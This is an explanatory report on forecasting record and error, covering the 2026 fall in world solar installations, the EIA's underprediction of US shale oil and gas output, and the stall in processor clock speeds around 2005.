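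The risk is growing in other countries too. In 2025, grids worldwide curtailed about 200 TWh of wind and solar output because they could not take it. Trend's *Energy crisis boosts shift to renewable sources* reports that the IEA expects curtailment to exceed 800 TWh in 2031, while wind and solar generation slightly more than doubles. The share lost would therefore almost double. In Spain, wholesale electricity prices were negative for 244 hours in 2024, 494 in 2025 and 700 in the first half of 2026, or about one hour in six in that half-year, EFE reports. In those hours, generators had to pay to deliver power. The IEA blames the combination of midday solar and the limited capacity of the power lines to France.

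Curtailment and low midday prices probably did not cause the 2026 fall by themselves. They affect many countries, while additions collapsed in China, which had just changed how it pays for solar power. But they help explain why that change mattered so much. Under the earlier fixed tariffs, Chinese developers had little reason to care what their electricity was worth at noon.

### What was public before the fall

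The reform and its deadline were public almost a year before 2026 began. A slump after such a deadline is common, and US wind power had one each time its main tax credit lapsed. By June 2025, the rush to beat the deadline was also visible in China's monthly figures. It was therefore fairly predictable by mid-2025 that China's market would shrink in 2026. The size of the fall was much harder to predict, because nobody knew how many projects developers had brought forward or what prices the auctions would produce.

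On 7 October 2025, the IEA published its yearly forecast, *Renewables 2025*. According to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), the IEA expected annual solar additions to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, then pass 600 GW in 2029 and approach 700 GW in 2030. The IEA cited policy changes in China and the United States, and warned about curtailment and negative prices. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported the same month that China's auctions were making projects less profitable.

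Readers who remembered the IEA's false alarms of the mid-2010s had reason to discount this warning. BloombergNEF's reversal two months later was better evidence, because the firm had not predicted a fall in decades. Its analyst Jenny Chase told pv magazine that China could not keep growing at its historical pace, so the world market was likely to flatten or even shrink. S&P Global Energy, another research firm, expected a larger fall, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*, though even that forecast now looks too mild. S&P expected China's additions to drop 24%, from about 287 GW to 218 GW in alternating-current terms, and the world's to drop by less than 10%.

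Slowing growth was a more ambiguous sign. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports that annual additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The yearly increase shrank from about 208 GW to 143 GW and then 69 GW. The first slowdown was visible by spring 2025, but 85% growth could not have lasted, and 32% was still faster than the 27% a year the IEA had calculated in 2019.

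Manufacturers' losses were another poor guide to timing. The IEA estimates that more than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money, and more than 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024, according to EFE. But the price war was already under way when installations were growing quickly. Companies had built factories for even faster growth, and the resulting glut made panels cheaper for buyers.

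Counting planned projects might have given better warning in a country with good records. Cremieux tested thirteen forecasting rules on US lists of planned power plants. All of them were wrong, but projecting from the previous year's construction was much further off. Few other countries keep lists that good. In the United Kingdom, planning permissions pointed to 17 GW of new solar in 2025, but builders completed less than 1 GW.

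### The scare of 2018

World solar growth had continued through abrupt policy changes before. Germany and Italy cut their subsidies in the early 2010s, and both markets shrank by more than half, but growth in China and Japan more than made up for it. The closest precedent came on 31 May 2018, when China's government suddenly stopped approving subsidised large solar farms and lowered its feed-in tariffs. China's additions fell from about 53 GW in 2017 to 44 GW in 2018 and 30 GW in 2019, according to official figures. World additions still stayed near 100 GW in 2018 and rose the next year, because Chinese factories cut their prices and developers elsewhere bought the panels.

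China's decline in 2018 was much easier for other countries to offset. Its solar additions fell by 9 GW that year, and other countries could offset that by installing about a fifth more than in 2017. According to BloombergNEF's October figures, China's additions are falling by at least 96 GW in 2026. Other countries would need to install 34% more than the 283 GW they added in 2025 to offset that, but their additions are growing by only about 9%. Panel prices also have little room to fall because most manufacturers are already losing money.

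The 2018 case shows that a long slump in China need not be permanent. China's annual solar additions did not pass their 2017 level until 2021, but then they grew faster than almost anyone had forecast.

### A pause or a lasting slowdown?

The fall may be only a pause, because it came mainly from one policy change in China. In June 2026, SolarPower Europe expected additions to fall by 24% in China and grow in every other region. It forecast a recovery from 2027, with 864 GW installed worldwide in 2030, according to Solarserver's *Globaler Photovoltaik-Ausbau im Jahr 2025 bei 664 Gigawatt* (2026). The energy crisis that followed the outbreak of the Iran war in February 2026 has also given governments a new reason to want solar power. In *Renewables 2026*, the IEA raised its forecast of new renewable capacity in emerging and developing economies outside China by about 20%, but cut its forecast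 for China by 5%, or 116 GW.

The large queue of projects may be weaker evidence for this view than its size suggests. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that projects with a combined capacity of 3,000 GW are at an advanced stage and waiting for a grid connection, 60% more than a year earlier. But Trend reports that all of that increase came from batteries and from renewable projects that include them. A long queue can also mean that grids lack the capacity to connect new projects.

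The IEA's figures suggest a lasting slowdown. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* that *Renewables 2026* forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar from 2026 to 2031. If 547 GW of that comes in 2026, additions over the next five years would average about 611 GW a year, less than builders installed in 2025. The IEA also highlights its forecast that the world will add 57% more renewable capacity in those six years than in the previous six. That works out at 800 GW a year, slightly below the 2025 level. The percentage is high because additions in 2020 and 2021 were so much smaller.

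BloombergNEF has also lowered its forecasts. In December 2025 it expected 688 GW in 2027 and 743 GW in 2028. Less than a year later it expected only 658 GW in 2030. De l'Epine argues that the world cannot reach 1,000 GW a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

Even SolarPower Europe forecasts much slower growth than before, with additions rising 9% a year from 612 GW in 2026 to 864 GW in 2030. If additions fell to 547 GW and then resumed growing at 27% a year, they would exceed 1,400 GW in 2030, and none of these three organisations forecasts a figure close to that. Forecasters have expected solar to level off many times before, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. But the slowdown from 2023 to 2025 is in the installation data, and it began before China's reform. Additions may well start rising again in 2027, but a return to the old growth rate looks unlikely.

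The *World Energy Outlook 2026* also projects nearly constant annual solar additions, which Cremieux reads as about 600 GW a year until 2040. Solar will still generate more electricity than coal by 2035 if governments carry out the policies they have announced, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. If solar generation grew by 600 TWh a year, it would roughly triple from 2,800 TWh in 2025 to 8,800 TWh in 2035.

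### Has the 540 GW scenario come true?

The IEA's estimate for 2026 is very close to the 540 GW a year in the Current Policies Scenario of its *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The IEA deserves some credit for this, because China's auctions were already in force when it published the scenario in November 2025, so their effects belonged in a projection based on current policies.

But the scenario gives an average for a decade, and 2026 is an unusually weak year because developers had rushed to finish projects in 2025. The IEA's own forecast for 2026 to 2031 is about 360 GW higher than the total from six years at 540 GW. Several governments have responded to the energy crisis with new targets and support, which the scenario leaves out by design. If new support elsewhere offsets a deeper slump in China, additions could stay near 540 GW for reasons that the scenario did not include.

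The IEA has also projected roughly level additions so often that one projection was likely to match the year growth stopped. Additions in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, since the effect of the rush should have faded by then and the IEA, BloombergNEF and SolarPower Europe all expect a recovery. If the world is still installing about 540 GW a year in 2028, the scenario will have been more accurate than all three forecasts.

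## Why did US shale oil and gas exceed official forecasts?

US crude oil output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 13.7 million in 2025, mostly because companies got far more out of each shale well than the EIA had assumed. The agency's projections from the early 2000s also assumed oil prices that were much too low. *Oil and Natural Gas Resources and Technology* (Van Wagener, 2018) reports that oil from shale and similarly dense rock, which the industry calls tight oil, rose from 17% of US crude output in 2008 to 54% in 2017. The shares for natural gas were almost the same.

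### How a shale well works

Shale can hold a lot of oil and gas, but its pores are so poorly connected that little of it flows into an ordinary well. Drillers bore straight down, often for a mile or two, then turn the bit sideways and drill through the shale for another mile or more. They line the hole with steel pipe and cement, and fire small explosive charges to perforate the pipe along a short stretch at the far end. Then they pump in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. When the pressure drops, the sand holds the cracks open, and oil and gas flow through them into the pipe. The crew seals off that stretch and repeats the process on the next one, working back along the well.

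The early oil comes from the cracks and the rock right beside them. After that, oil has to seep through dense rock to reach a crack, and the pressure driving it keeps falling. *2016 Tight Oil Reality Check* (David Hughes, 2016) found that tight oil wells typically lose 75–85% of their output in three years.

The EIA estimates a well's future output by fitting a curve to its monthly production. The curve starts as a hyperbola, so the percentage decline gets smaller each year. In the simplest version, output after t years is q / (1 + Dt), where q is the initial output and D is the initial rate of decline. If D is 4/3, output drops to 43% of its initial level after one year, 27% after two and 20% after three. Once the decline has slowed to 10% a year, the EIA assumes it stays there. The well's estimated ultimate recovery is its total production over 30 years.

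According to Hughes, a shale field would lose 30–45% of its output each year if drilling stopped. Suppose a field produces 1 million barrels per day (b/d) and would lose 40% of that in a year. If each new well adds 400 b/d, companies must drill 1,000 wells to keep output level. If each new well adds 25% more, or 500 b/d, drilling 1,000 wells raises the field's output by 100,000 b/d. Modest gains per well can therefore make a field's output grow instead of staying level, and a drop in drilling reduces output within months.

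Wells improved partly because companies drilled longer horizontal sections, cracked the rock in more places and pumped in more water and sand. They also learned where the best rock was. The best areas can yield up to ten times more per well than poor areas of the same field. In the Eagle Ford field in Texas, average recovery rose from about 50,000 barrels per well in 2008 to over 200,000 in 2014, or about 26% a year. Some of that gain came from choosing better locations. If half of a company's wells yield 300,000 barrels and half yield 100,000, drilling only in the better area raises its average from 200,000 to 300,000 with no change in technology, but it also uses up the good locations sooner.

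### The record for oil

Before the shale boom, the EIA expected the United States to depend increasingly on foreign oil. In its 2004 outlook, it projected that net imports would rise from 54% of petroleum demand in 2002 to 70% in 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA annual outlook sees higher natural gas prices*. In its 2006 outlook, it projected 60% for 2025, assuming higher oil prices and therefore more domestic drilling and less demand. The country instead became a net exporter of petroleum in late 2019.

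Later editions are a better test of whether the underprediction was systematic, because by then the EIA had years of data on shale. The 2016 edition projected that crude output would reach a record 11.3 million b/d in 2040, but actual output averaged about 12.3 million in 2019. The 2018 edition projected that output would grow to 11.1 million b/d in 2022 and then stay between 11 and 12 million until 2050. Like the IEA's solar projections, it showed growth levelling off from a higher starting point.

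In the 2018 edition, even the scenario with more plentiful resources and faster technological progress showed the United States becoming a net exporter of petroleum only in 2021. The EIA published that projection less than two years before the country actually became one.

| Edition | Measure | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Net petroleum imports, 2025 | 70% of demand | Net exporter |
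| 2006 | Net petroleum imports, 2025 | 60% of demand | Net exporter |
| 2016 | Crude oil output, 2040 | 11.3 million b/d | 12.3 million b/d in 2019 |
| 2018 | Crude oil output, 2022 | 11.1 million b/d | About 12 million b/d |
| 2018 | Crude oil output, 2022–2050 | 11–12 million b/d | 13.7 million b/d in 2025 |
| 2025 | Crude oil output, 2027 or 2028 | About 14.0 million b/d | 14.3 million b/d forecast for 2027 |

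The 2025 projection comes from EIA's *U.S. hydrocarbon production supported by export growth in long-term projections*. That projection looks close so far, though the 2026 oil shock has raised the forecast for 2027.

These errors are much smaller than the IEA's errors on solar. The 2018 edition was about 7% too low for 2022 and 12–20% too low for 2025. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) found an average error of 19.4% for crude output across all editions since 1994, with 31.6% of the projections too high. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, from before the boom, gave an average error of 5.2% for editions made with the same modelling system, with 53% of projections too high. The EIA did not tend to underpredict oil until shale arrived.

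### The record for gas

In that earlier review, 70% of the projections of gas output were too high. EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* shows that the 1997 AEO projected output of 24.3 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) for 2010. The country produced about 21.3 Tcf that year, even with the shale boom under way.

By the early 2000s the EIA expected the United States to import much more liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2003* assumed that companies would reopen and expand the existing import terminals and build three more by 2025. The 2005 edition projected LNG imports of 6.4 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) in 2025, and the 2006 edition lowered that to 4.1 Tcf, according to Petroleum News. In 2025 the United States instead exported 15 billion cubic feet of LNG a day, or about 5.5 Tcf a year, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy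 Outlook* (2026). The 2005 projection was therefore wrong by almost 12 Tcf.

The EIA's gas forecasts also missed by more than its oil forecasts relative to its own range of scenarios, since gas output in some years exceeded even the high-supply scenario. The EIA's retrospective of February 2026 found that oil output generally stayed between the high and low scenarios, although it grew faster than even the scenarios with more resources and faster progress had projected. Underestimating gas also made other projections wrong. Cheap gas displaced coal in power stations, and 97.8% of the EIA's projections of coal-fired electricity since the 2007 edition were too high.

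In the 2018 edition, a decade into the boom, the EIA still expected gas growth to slow sooner than it did. It projected that output would grow by more than 5% a year until 2021, then by 1% a year to 43 Tcf in 2050. Working backwards from 2050 gives about 33 Tcf for 2024, but the US produced nearly 38 Tcf that year.

### Why were the projections too low?

Oil prices explain much of the error in the early editions. The 2004 edition assumed that refiners would pay about $24 a barrel for imported crude in 2011, in 2002 dollars. That was 71% too low after adjusting for inflation. Few companies would have drilled expensive shale wells at $24 a barrel, so there was little reason to project a boom based on that price.

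Later editions overestimated oil prices instead, and still underpredicted output. The 2012 edition assumed a price for 2019 more than twice the actual one. The 2016 edition assumed $70 a barrel for 2019, in 2015 dollars, but refiners paid $58. Lower prices should have meant less drilling and less oil, yet output in 2019 was already above the 2016 edition's figure for 2040. The price was low partly because shale had added so much supply, which is further evidence that companies could produce far more at a given price than the EIA's model allowed.

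The model's assumptions about productivity were cautious. Van Wagener, who led work on its oil and gas module, explains that the 2018 edition had recovery per well rising by 1% a year in shale areas that companies were already developing. In undeveloped areas, it had recovery rising by 3% a year, and by 6% once drilling began. It also had drilling costs falling by 1% a year. Growth of 1% a year raises recovery per well by 8% over eight years, whereas growth of 10% a year would more than double it.

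Forecasters had reason to be cautious. Van Wagener divides a shale field's life into four phases. Companies explore, then find the best areas and improve their methods quickly, then concentrate on cutting costs. Finally, they crowd more wells into the good areas and move into worse ones, so average recovery per well falls. The Eagle Ford seemed to be following this pattern, because its average slipped in 2015 and 2016 as neighbouring wells began to compete for the same oil. But the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, was at an earlier stage and had much more room to grow. The EIA expects it to produce 6.8 million b/d in 2026, about half of the national total.

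Resource estimates had similar problems. Analysts estimate how much oil a field can yield by roughly multiplying the number of wells that would fit by the expected recovery per well. The estimate goes up if wells improve or if drillers reach another layer of oil-bearing rock. An estimate based on existing wells therefore tends to be too low while methods are improving. In a field with few wells, though, analysts have to borrow assumptions from elsewhere, and the estimate can be far too high.

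### The Monterey estimate and the price crashes

The EIA's largest mistake about a single shale field was an overestimate. It had estimated that California's Monterey shale held about two-thirds of the country's technically recoverable tight oil, meaning oil that companies could extract with existing technology regardless of cost. Hughes disputed that figure in a 2013 report, and the EIA later cut its Monterey estimate by 96%, which alone would have reduced the national estimate by 64%. National output still kept exceeding the projections because companies were producing most of their oil elsewhere. Neither the original Monterey estimate nor the later cut was a good guide to how much oil companies would produce.

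Tight oil output also fell sharply when prices did. US oil prices dropped from above $97 a barrel in 2014 to about $50 that winter. Tight oil output peaked in March 2015 and was down 13% by June 2016. Hughes put the drop at 19% by November 2016, or more than 1 million b/d, using EIA estimates for the latest months. Total petroleum output, which includes liquids from natural gas, fell much less. The Department of Energy reports that it rose 88% from 2008 to 2015, then slipped from just over 12.5 million b/d to 12.3 million in 2016.

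In 2020 the pandemic cut demand for fuel, and crude output fell from about 12.3 million to 11.3 million b/d. It didn't start growing again until 2022. Output recovered from both falls, but someone who extrapolated the boom in 2014 or 2019 would have been too optimistic for several years, and might have concluded that shale was finished.

### Was David Hughes right?

Hughes worked for the Geological Survey of Canada for 32 years and then wrote a series of reports for the Post Carbon Institute arguing that the EIA was too optimistic about shale. He thought that companies were using up the best drilling locations and that better technology couldn't make up for poor rock. In 2014 he forecast output from the Eagle Ford and the Bakken, a field centred on North Dakota. The EIA's projection of their combined output up to 2040 was 42% higher than his most likely case. By mid-2016 output was 31% below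 its peak in the Eagle Ford and 18% below in the Bakken.

His view of the Eagle Ford and the Bakken still looks reasonable, though he underestimated how far the Bakken could recover. The Eagle Ford has never returned to its 2015 peak. The Bakken reached about 1.5 million b/d in late 2019, up from an earlier peak of about 1.2 million, but has since fallen back to roughly that earlier level. His 42% refers to total output up to 2040, so it is too early to say whether he or the EIA will be closer.

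Hughes was wrong about the country as a whole. He called the 2016 edition's projection of 11.3 million b/d in 2040 "very bullish", and output passed that level within three years. The growth came mainly from the Permian. Hughes had noticed that wells there were improving faster than anywhere else, but he made detailed forecasts only for the Bakken and the Eagle Ford.

Hughes also misread the EIA's revisions. Between the 2014 and 2016 editions, the agency raised its projection of total tight oil output up to 2040 by 37%. Hughes saw such large changes as a reason to doubt its methods. They were a sign of unreliability, but the EIA was revising in the right direction and hadn't gone far enough. The 2016 projection averages about 5.5 million b/d, less than the Permian alone now produces, though some Permian oil comes from conventional wells.

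*Shale Reality Check 2021* (Hughes, 2021) judged the EIA's projections to 2050 "highly to extremely optimistic". US crude output has grown by about a fifth since then, but Hughes's claim covers three decades, and his argument about good drilling locations gets stronger as companies use them up. Van Wagener's account of how shale fields age supports his concern. The disagreement is mainly about timing, and so far Hughes has expected the decline much too early.

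### Has output reached a plateau in 2026?

US crude output in late 2026 is at or near a record. It averaged 13.991 million b/d in September, 4,000 b/d below the monthly record of October 2025, according to iDNES.cz's *ExxonMobil chce v roce 2027 těžit nejvíc ropy a plynu*. Gas output was also just below its record, set in August. Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026) gives a higher EIA estimate for the week ending 27 November, but weekly estimates are less reliable than monthly data.

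The EIA's November forecast puts average crude output at 13.85 million b/d in 2026 and 14.30 million in 2027, up from 13.66 million in 2025, according to Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026). Growth in 2026 would be about 1.4%, compared with an average of about 5% a year from 2017 to 2025.

That growth is weak given how much prices have risen. The Iran war and restrictions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz took up to 10.9 million b/d of Middle Eastern production off the market. The main US oil price averaged $84 a barrel through August, up from $65 in 2025, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). In a March survey, oil executives said they needed $63–69 a barrel to cover costs in the two main parts of the Permian. Even so, monthly output in September was no higher than eleven months earlier.

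Shale output appears to have already stopped growing outside the Permian. In September the EIA expected 2026 output to rise by about 0.2 million b/d in the Permian and 0.1 million b/d in the Gulf of Mexico, where companies have opened new offshore projects. Together, those gains are at least as large as the expected national increase, so combined output from all other areas would be flat or slightly lower.

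Before the war, the EIA expected national output to level off and then fall. In December 2025, EIA (2025) forecast a small decline in 2026. A month later, EIA (2026) forecast that output would stay near its record in 2026 and then fall 2% in 2027, to 13.3 million b/d. About 70% of that fall would be onshore in the lower 48 states, based on figures in Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Crude Oil Production Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026). JPT's *EIA predicts near term US production to remain near 2025 levels* reports two reasons for the expected fall. Companies were drilling less, and the EIA expected this to outweigh improvements in their wells. It also expected US oil to sell for $52 a barrel in 2026 and $50 in 2027, too little to cover the cost of many new wells.

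Those signs were visible in advance, but they depended on the price of oil. In February, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) assumed that Brent crude, the international benchmark, would average $53 in 2027. By October it assumed $84, nearly 60% more, and the higher price had raised its forecast for US output by 1 million b/d, or about 8%.

The shock may not have fully affected production yet, because new wells take months to plan, drill and fracture. Tretbar (2026), in *News From the Oil Patch; Crude production to new records*, counts 599 active drilling rigs in late September, 50 more than a year earlier. Some of the growth forecast for 2027 will come from outside shale, including a 13% rise in Alaska that EIA (2026) attributes to two new projects. Shale output may also rise for a year or so, but the decline that the EIA expected in January becomes likely again if oil prices return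 to the $50s.

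## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising around 2005?

Clock speeds stopped rising because chips were getting too hot. Intel's processors went from 100 megahertz in 1991 to 2,000 megahertz, or 2 gigahertz (GHz), in 2001, according to Young's *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (2005). They reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004. Intel then took ten years to release a desktop chip with a standard speed of 4.0 GHz, as Semiconductor Engineering (2014) reports. Transistors kept shrinking during that time, but chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much with each new generation. A faster clock therefore used more power, and nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat.

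### What sets the clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock is a signal that starts each one. At every tick, storage circuits release their values into a chain of logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation. The result has to reach the next storage circuit before the next tick. If the chain has 20 gates and each takes 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the step takes 500 picoseconds, so the clock can tick 2 billion times a second (2 GHz).

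Designers can raise the clock speed with faster gates or shorter chains of gates. If each gate takes 17.5 picoseconds instead of 25, the clock can run at almost 2.9 GHz. If the chain has 10 gates instead of 20, the clock can run at 4 GHz, but the processor then needs twice as many steps to finish an instruction. Engineers call this a deeper pipeline, because the processor works on many instructions at once, each at a different step.

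### Dennard scaling

Every time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power this takes is P = C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance that switches in each cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. A 30% cut in voltage therefore roughly halves the power.

Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is the rule that shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Shekhar Borkar, who led circuit research at Intel, worked through one generation of shrinkage in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999). If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%, its area halves and its insulating layer gets 30% thinner, which together reduce its capacitance by 30%. Gates also take 30% less time to switch, so the clock can run 43% faster (1/0.7 = 1.43). The table gives each quantity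 as a multiple of its value in the previous generation.

| Same circuit, one generation later | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

A hypothetical chip of one square centimetre uses 50 watts at 1 GHz. If voltage falls, the next generation fits the same circuit into half the area and runs it at 1.43 GHz on about 25 watts. Filling the other half with new circuits brings the chip back to 50 watts. If voltage stays fixed, the full chip uses 102 watts after one generation and about 425 watts after three. To stay at 50 watts in the next generation, the maker can either keep the old number of transistors and run them 43% faster, or double the transistors and slow the clock to 700 MHz.

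Borkar found that chip makers had kept voltage fixed before, until the generation with 0.8-micron features, which Intel was using in 1991, and that power rose steeply as a result. The increase was manageable because early processors used only a few watts, but by 2004 desktop processors used more than 100.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In Borkar's estimates for a chip at 30°C, each 80-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten.

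Borkar assumed that the threshold voltage would fall by 15% a generation, starting from 450 millivolts, and that leakage current from a transistor of given width would rise fivefold. Chips were also gaining transistors, so their total leakage current would rise 7.5 times. The lower supply voltage would offset part of that increase, so leakage power would rise about fivefold per generation while switching power stayed constant. If leakage took 2 watts of a 100-watt chip, it would take 50 watts two generations later and 250 watts after three. Leakage also heats the chip, and hot transistors leak more than cool ones.

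This estimate was about right. The hardware website AnandTech reported in 2005 that leakage had wasted a few watts in the first Pentium 4, Intel's main desktop processor of the time. Two generations later, leakage took 40–58 watts, or 35–50% of the 115 watts that the fastest Pentium 4 used. Some of that was a different kind of leakage, through the insulating layer, which had become a few atoms thick.

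Dennard scaling requires voltage to fall by 30% a generation, but it had never fallen quite that quickly. Trends fitted in Kogge's lecture *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011) imply that it fell by about 21% a generation before 2004 and 7% afterwards. If clocks had kept speeding up in line with transistors after 2004, power per unit of area would have risen by about three-quarters each generation.

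### Why clocks outran the theory

Borkar found that the frequency of Intel's processors had doubled in each generation, compared with a theoretical gain of 43%. Since 2 divided by 1.43 is 1.4, something other than smaller transistors was adding another 40% each time. He checked whether designers had made transistors larger than necessary and found that they hadn't. He attributed the extra speed to shorter chains of gates and to circuit techniques that made each gate faster than shrinkage alone would.

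Neither source of extra speed could last indefinitely. A chain needs at least one gate, and storing each step's result takes time, so when steps are very short, storage takes up much of the cycle. Deep pipelines also lose more work when a processor predicts the wrong next instruction. On the last major version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, a wrong prediction wasted 31 steps.

Performance growth was already slowing while clock speeds were rising rapidly. Swedish researchers cited by AnandTech found that processor performance grew by about 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 but by 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. By Young's figures, clock speed grew by 26% a year from 1991 to 1997 and by 50% a year over the next four years. One reason for the mismatch was that memory speed grew by only about 10% a year, so fast processors spent more of their time waiting for data.

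The extra speed also used extra power. Borkar's trends were a doubling of frequency, a 30% cut in voltage, 30–35% more switching capacitance per unit of area and chips 25% larger. Together, these raise power by about 60% a generation, even with voltage falling on schedule, so clock speeds could not have kept doubling even if Dennard scaling had continued.

### Did the industry underpredict clock speeds?

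The best record of what the industry expected is a series of roadmaps, each looking about 15 years ahead. US chip makers published national editions from 1992, and an international group took over at the end of the decade. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, explain that the 1994 edition assumed Moore's law, the regular multiplication of transistors per chip, would continue for the whole period. Many experts doubted this, but the organisers could not agree on how to model a slowdown.

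The table compares the clock speeds projected in three editions of the roadmap with those of Intel's processors, all in MHz. The projections are for the "local clock", the speed of the fastest circuits on a high-performance chip. The 1997 projections come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), the 1999 projections from *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), an update that reprints them, and the 2001 projections from slides by Kahng (2002).

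| Year | 1997 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | Intel's processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 750 | – | – | 400 |
| 2001 | 1,500 | 1,767 | 1,684 | 2,000 |
| 2002 | – | 2,100 | 2,317 | 3,060 |
| 2004 | – | 2,952 | 3,990 | 3,800 |
| 2005 | – | 3,500 | 5,173 | 3,800 |
| 2007 | – | – | 6,739 | Below 4,000 |
| 2011 | – | 10,000 | – | Below 4,000 |
| 2012 | 10,000 | – | – | Below 4,000 |
| 2014 | – | 13,500 | – | 4,000 |

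All three editions underpredicted clock speeds for 2001, and both later ones also underpredicted them for 2002. The 1997 edition predicted that frequency would double in four years, but Intel's clock speed rose fivefold. Because the forecast started well above Intel's speed, it was only 25% too low after four years, a small error compared with those in solar power forecasts.

Indirect evidence also suggests that forecasts made before 1997 underpredicted clock speeds. The 1994 roadmap forecast 0.13-micron features for 2004, but Intel was using them by 2001. Smaller transistors are faster, so a roadmap that placed them three years too late would tend to set clock speeds too low as well. At Intel, Yu (1996) wrote that processors had outperformed the company's 1989 vision "by quite a lot". He noted that manufacturing had advanced roughly as expected and that design had increased frequency further.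 Borkar found the same three years later.

The 2001 edition then overcorrected. The 1999 edition had projected 3,500 MHz for 2005, which was 8% too low. The 2001 edition raised this to 5,173 MHz, which was 36% too high. It projected that frequency would grow 32% a year up to 2005, compared with 19% in the 1999 edition. The roadmap committee had seen transistors shrink ahead of schedule, and in 2000 it chose the most aggressive of three scenarios to base its update on. That choice looked reasonable in 2002, when Intel's chips were still well ahead of even the new projections.

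The 1997 edition already projected 10 GHz by 2012, so overcorrection doesn't explain the longest-range figures. The voltages in the 1999 edition explain much more. It projected that the supply would fall from 1.8 volts in 1999 to 0.6 volts in 2011, which cuts V² by a factor of nine and more than offsets an eightfold rise in frequency. It could therefore project 10 GHz on only 174 watts. According to roadmap data in Kogge's lecture, the voltage was 1.0 in 2010. With the same capacitance, a chip at 10 GHz and 0.6 volts uses as much switching power as one at 1.0 volts and 3.6 GHz, which is close to where clock speeds settled.

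How accurate the forecasts were depends somewhat on which clock speed one compares. Some of the Pentium 4's adding circuits ran at twice its advertised speed, or 7.6 GHz in the 3.8 GHz chip. By that measure, even the 2001 edition's forecast for 2005 was too low. The 1999 edition also gave a lower forecast for signals that cross the whole chip, of 2,000 MHz in 2005 and 3,600 MHz in 2014. The 2005 figure was far too low, but the 2014 figure was within 10% of Intel's standard speed that year. Advertised speed is the fairest comparison here because it is the trend that people cite.

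Roadmap figures were also partly targets. The 1997 edition explains that leading companies tried to reach them ahead of schedule, and it predicts that many of its figures will be obsolete within two or three years. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003), a chapter of a later edition, describes the roadmap as a technology assessment only, though. Companies that beat a figure may have been doing what the roadmap encouraged, so the early misses are weaker evidence that experts misjudged the technology. The 10 GHz figure still shows a misjudgment, because nobody would have set it as a target if they had believed the industry would stop below 4 GHz.

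### The warnings

Borkar's 1999 article gave the clearest early warning. He calculated that if the trends continued, a processor would use about 2,000 watts in 2010, up from 100 in 1999. If voltage stopped falling, it could use 10,000 watts. Chips already produced more heat per square centimetre than the coil of a kitchen hot plate. He concluded that power would become the main limit on performance.

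But he did not predict that clock speeds would stop rising. He proposed keeping chips small and continuing to lower the voltage, which he thought would hold power to between 100 and 200 watts. He did ask whether making gates 30% faster every generation was still a sensible goal, given how much power it required. A careful reader in 1999 could have concluded that some trend would have to change, but not that it would be clock speed, or when.

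Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, made a similar point at a chip conference in February 2001. He said that if power density kept rising at the same rate, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and as hot as the surface of the sun by about 2015.

Other warnings were less specific. The 1997 roadmap cautioned that circuit speeds would soon reach fundamental limits without new designs, mainly because of the distance signals had to travel. Even in a vacuum, a signal takes a tenth of a nanosecond to travel three centimetres, which is a whole clock cycle at 10 GHz. Its successor, ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), described new circuit and system designs as essential for performance to keep growing at its historical rate. Engineers could get around slow wires by adding amplifiers along them and extra pipeline steps, but both use power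 and therefore produce more heat.

### The forecasts of 10 and 30 GHz

Intel was predicting much faster chips in the same years. When ordinary PCs ran at 450 MHz, Albert Yu, who ran its processor business, forecast that by 2011 a chip would have a billion transistors, run at 10 GHz and carry out 100 billion instructions a second, according to AFCEA, a military electronics association. Only his clock speed forecast was badly wrong. Young lists an Intel chip with 1.7 billion transistors in 2005, and processors reached roughly 100 billion operations a second by about 2011.

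In early 2002 Intel demonstrated a 4 GHz chip and said it had good reason to expect the Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 GHz. According to Semiconductor Engineering, there were predictions that same year of 30 GHz by 2010. Reaching 30 GHz would have required clock speeds to grow by about a third a year from the 3.06 GHz Intel reached in November 2002. They had grown faster than that since 1997.

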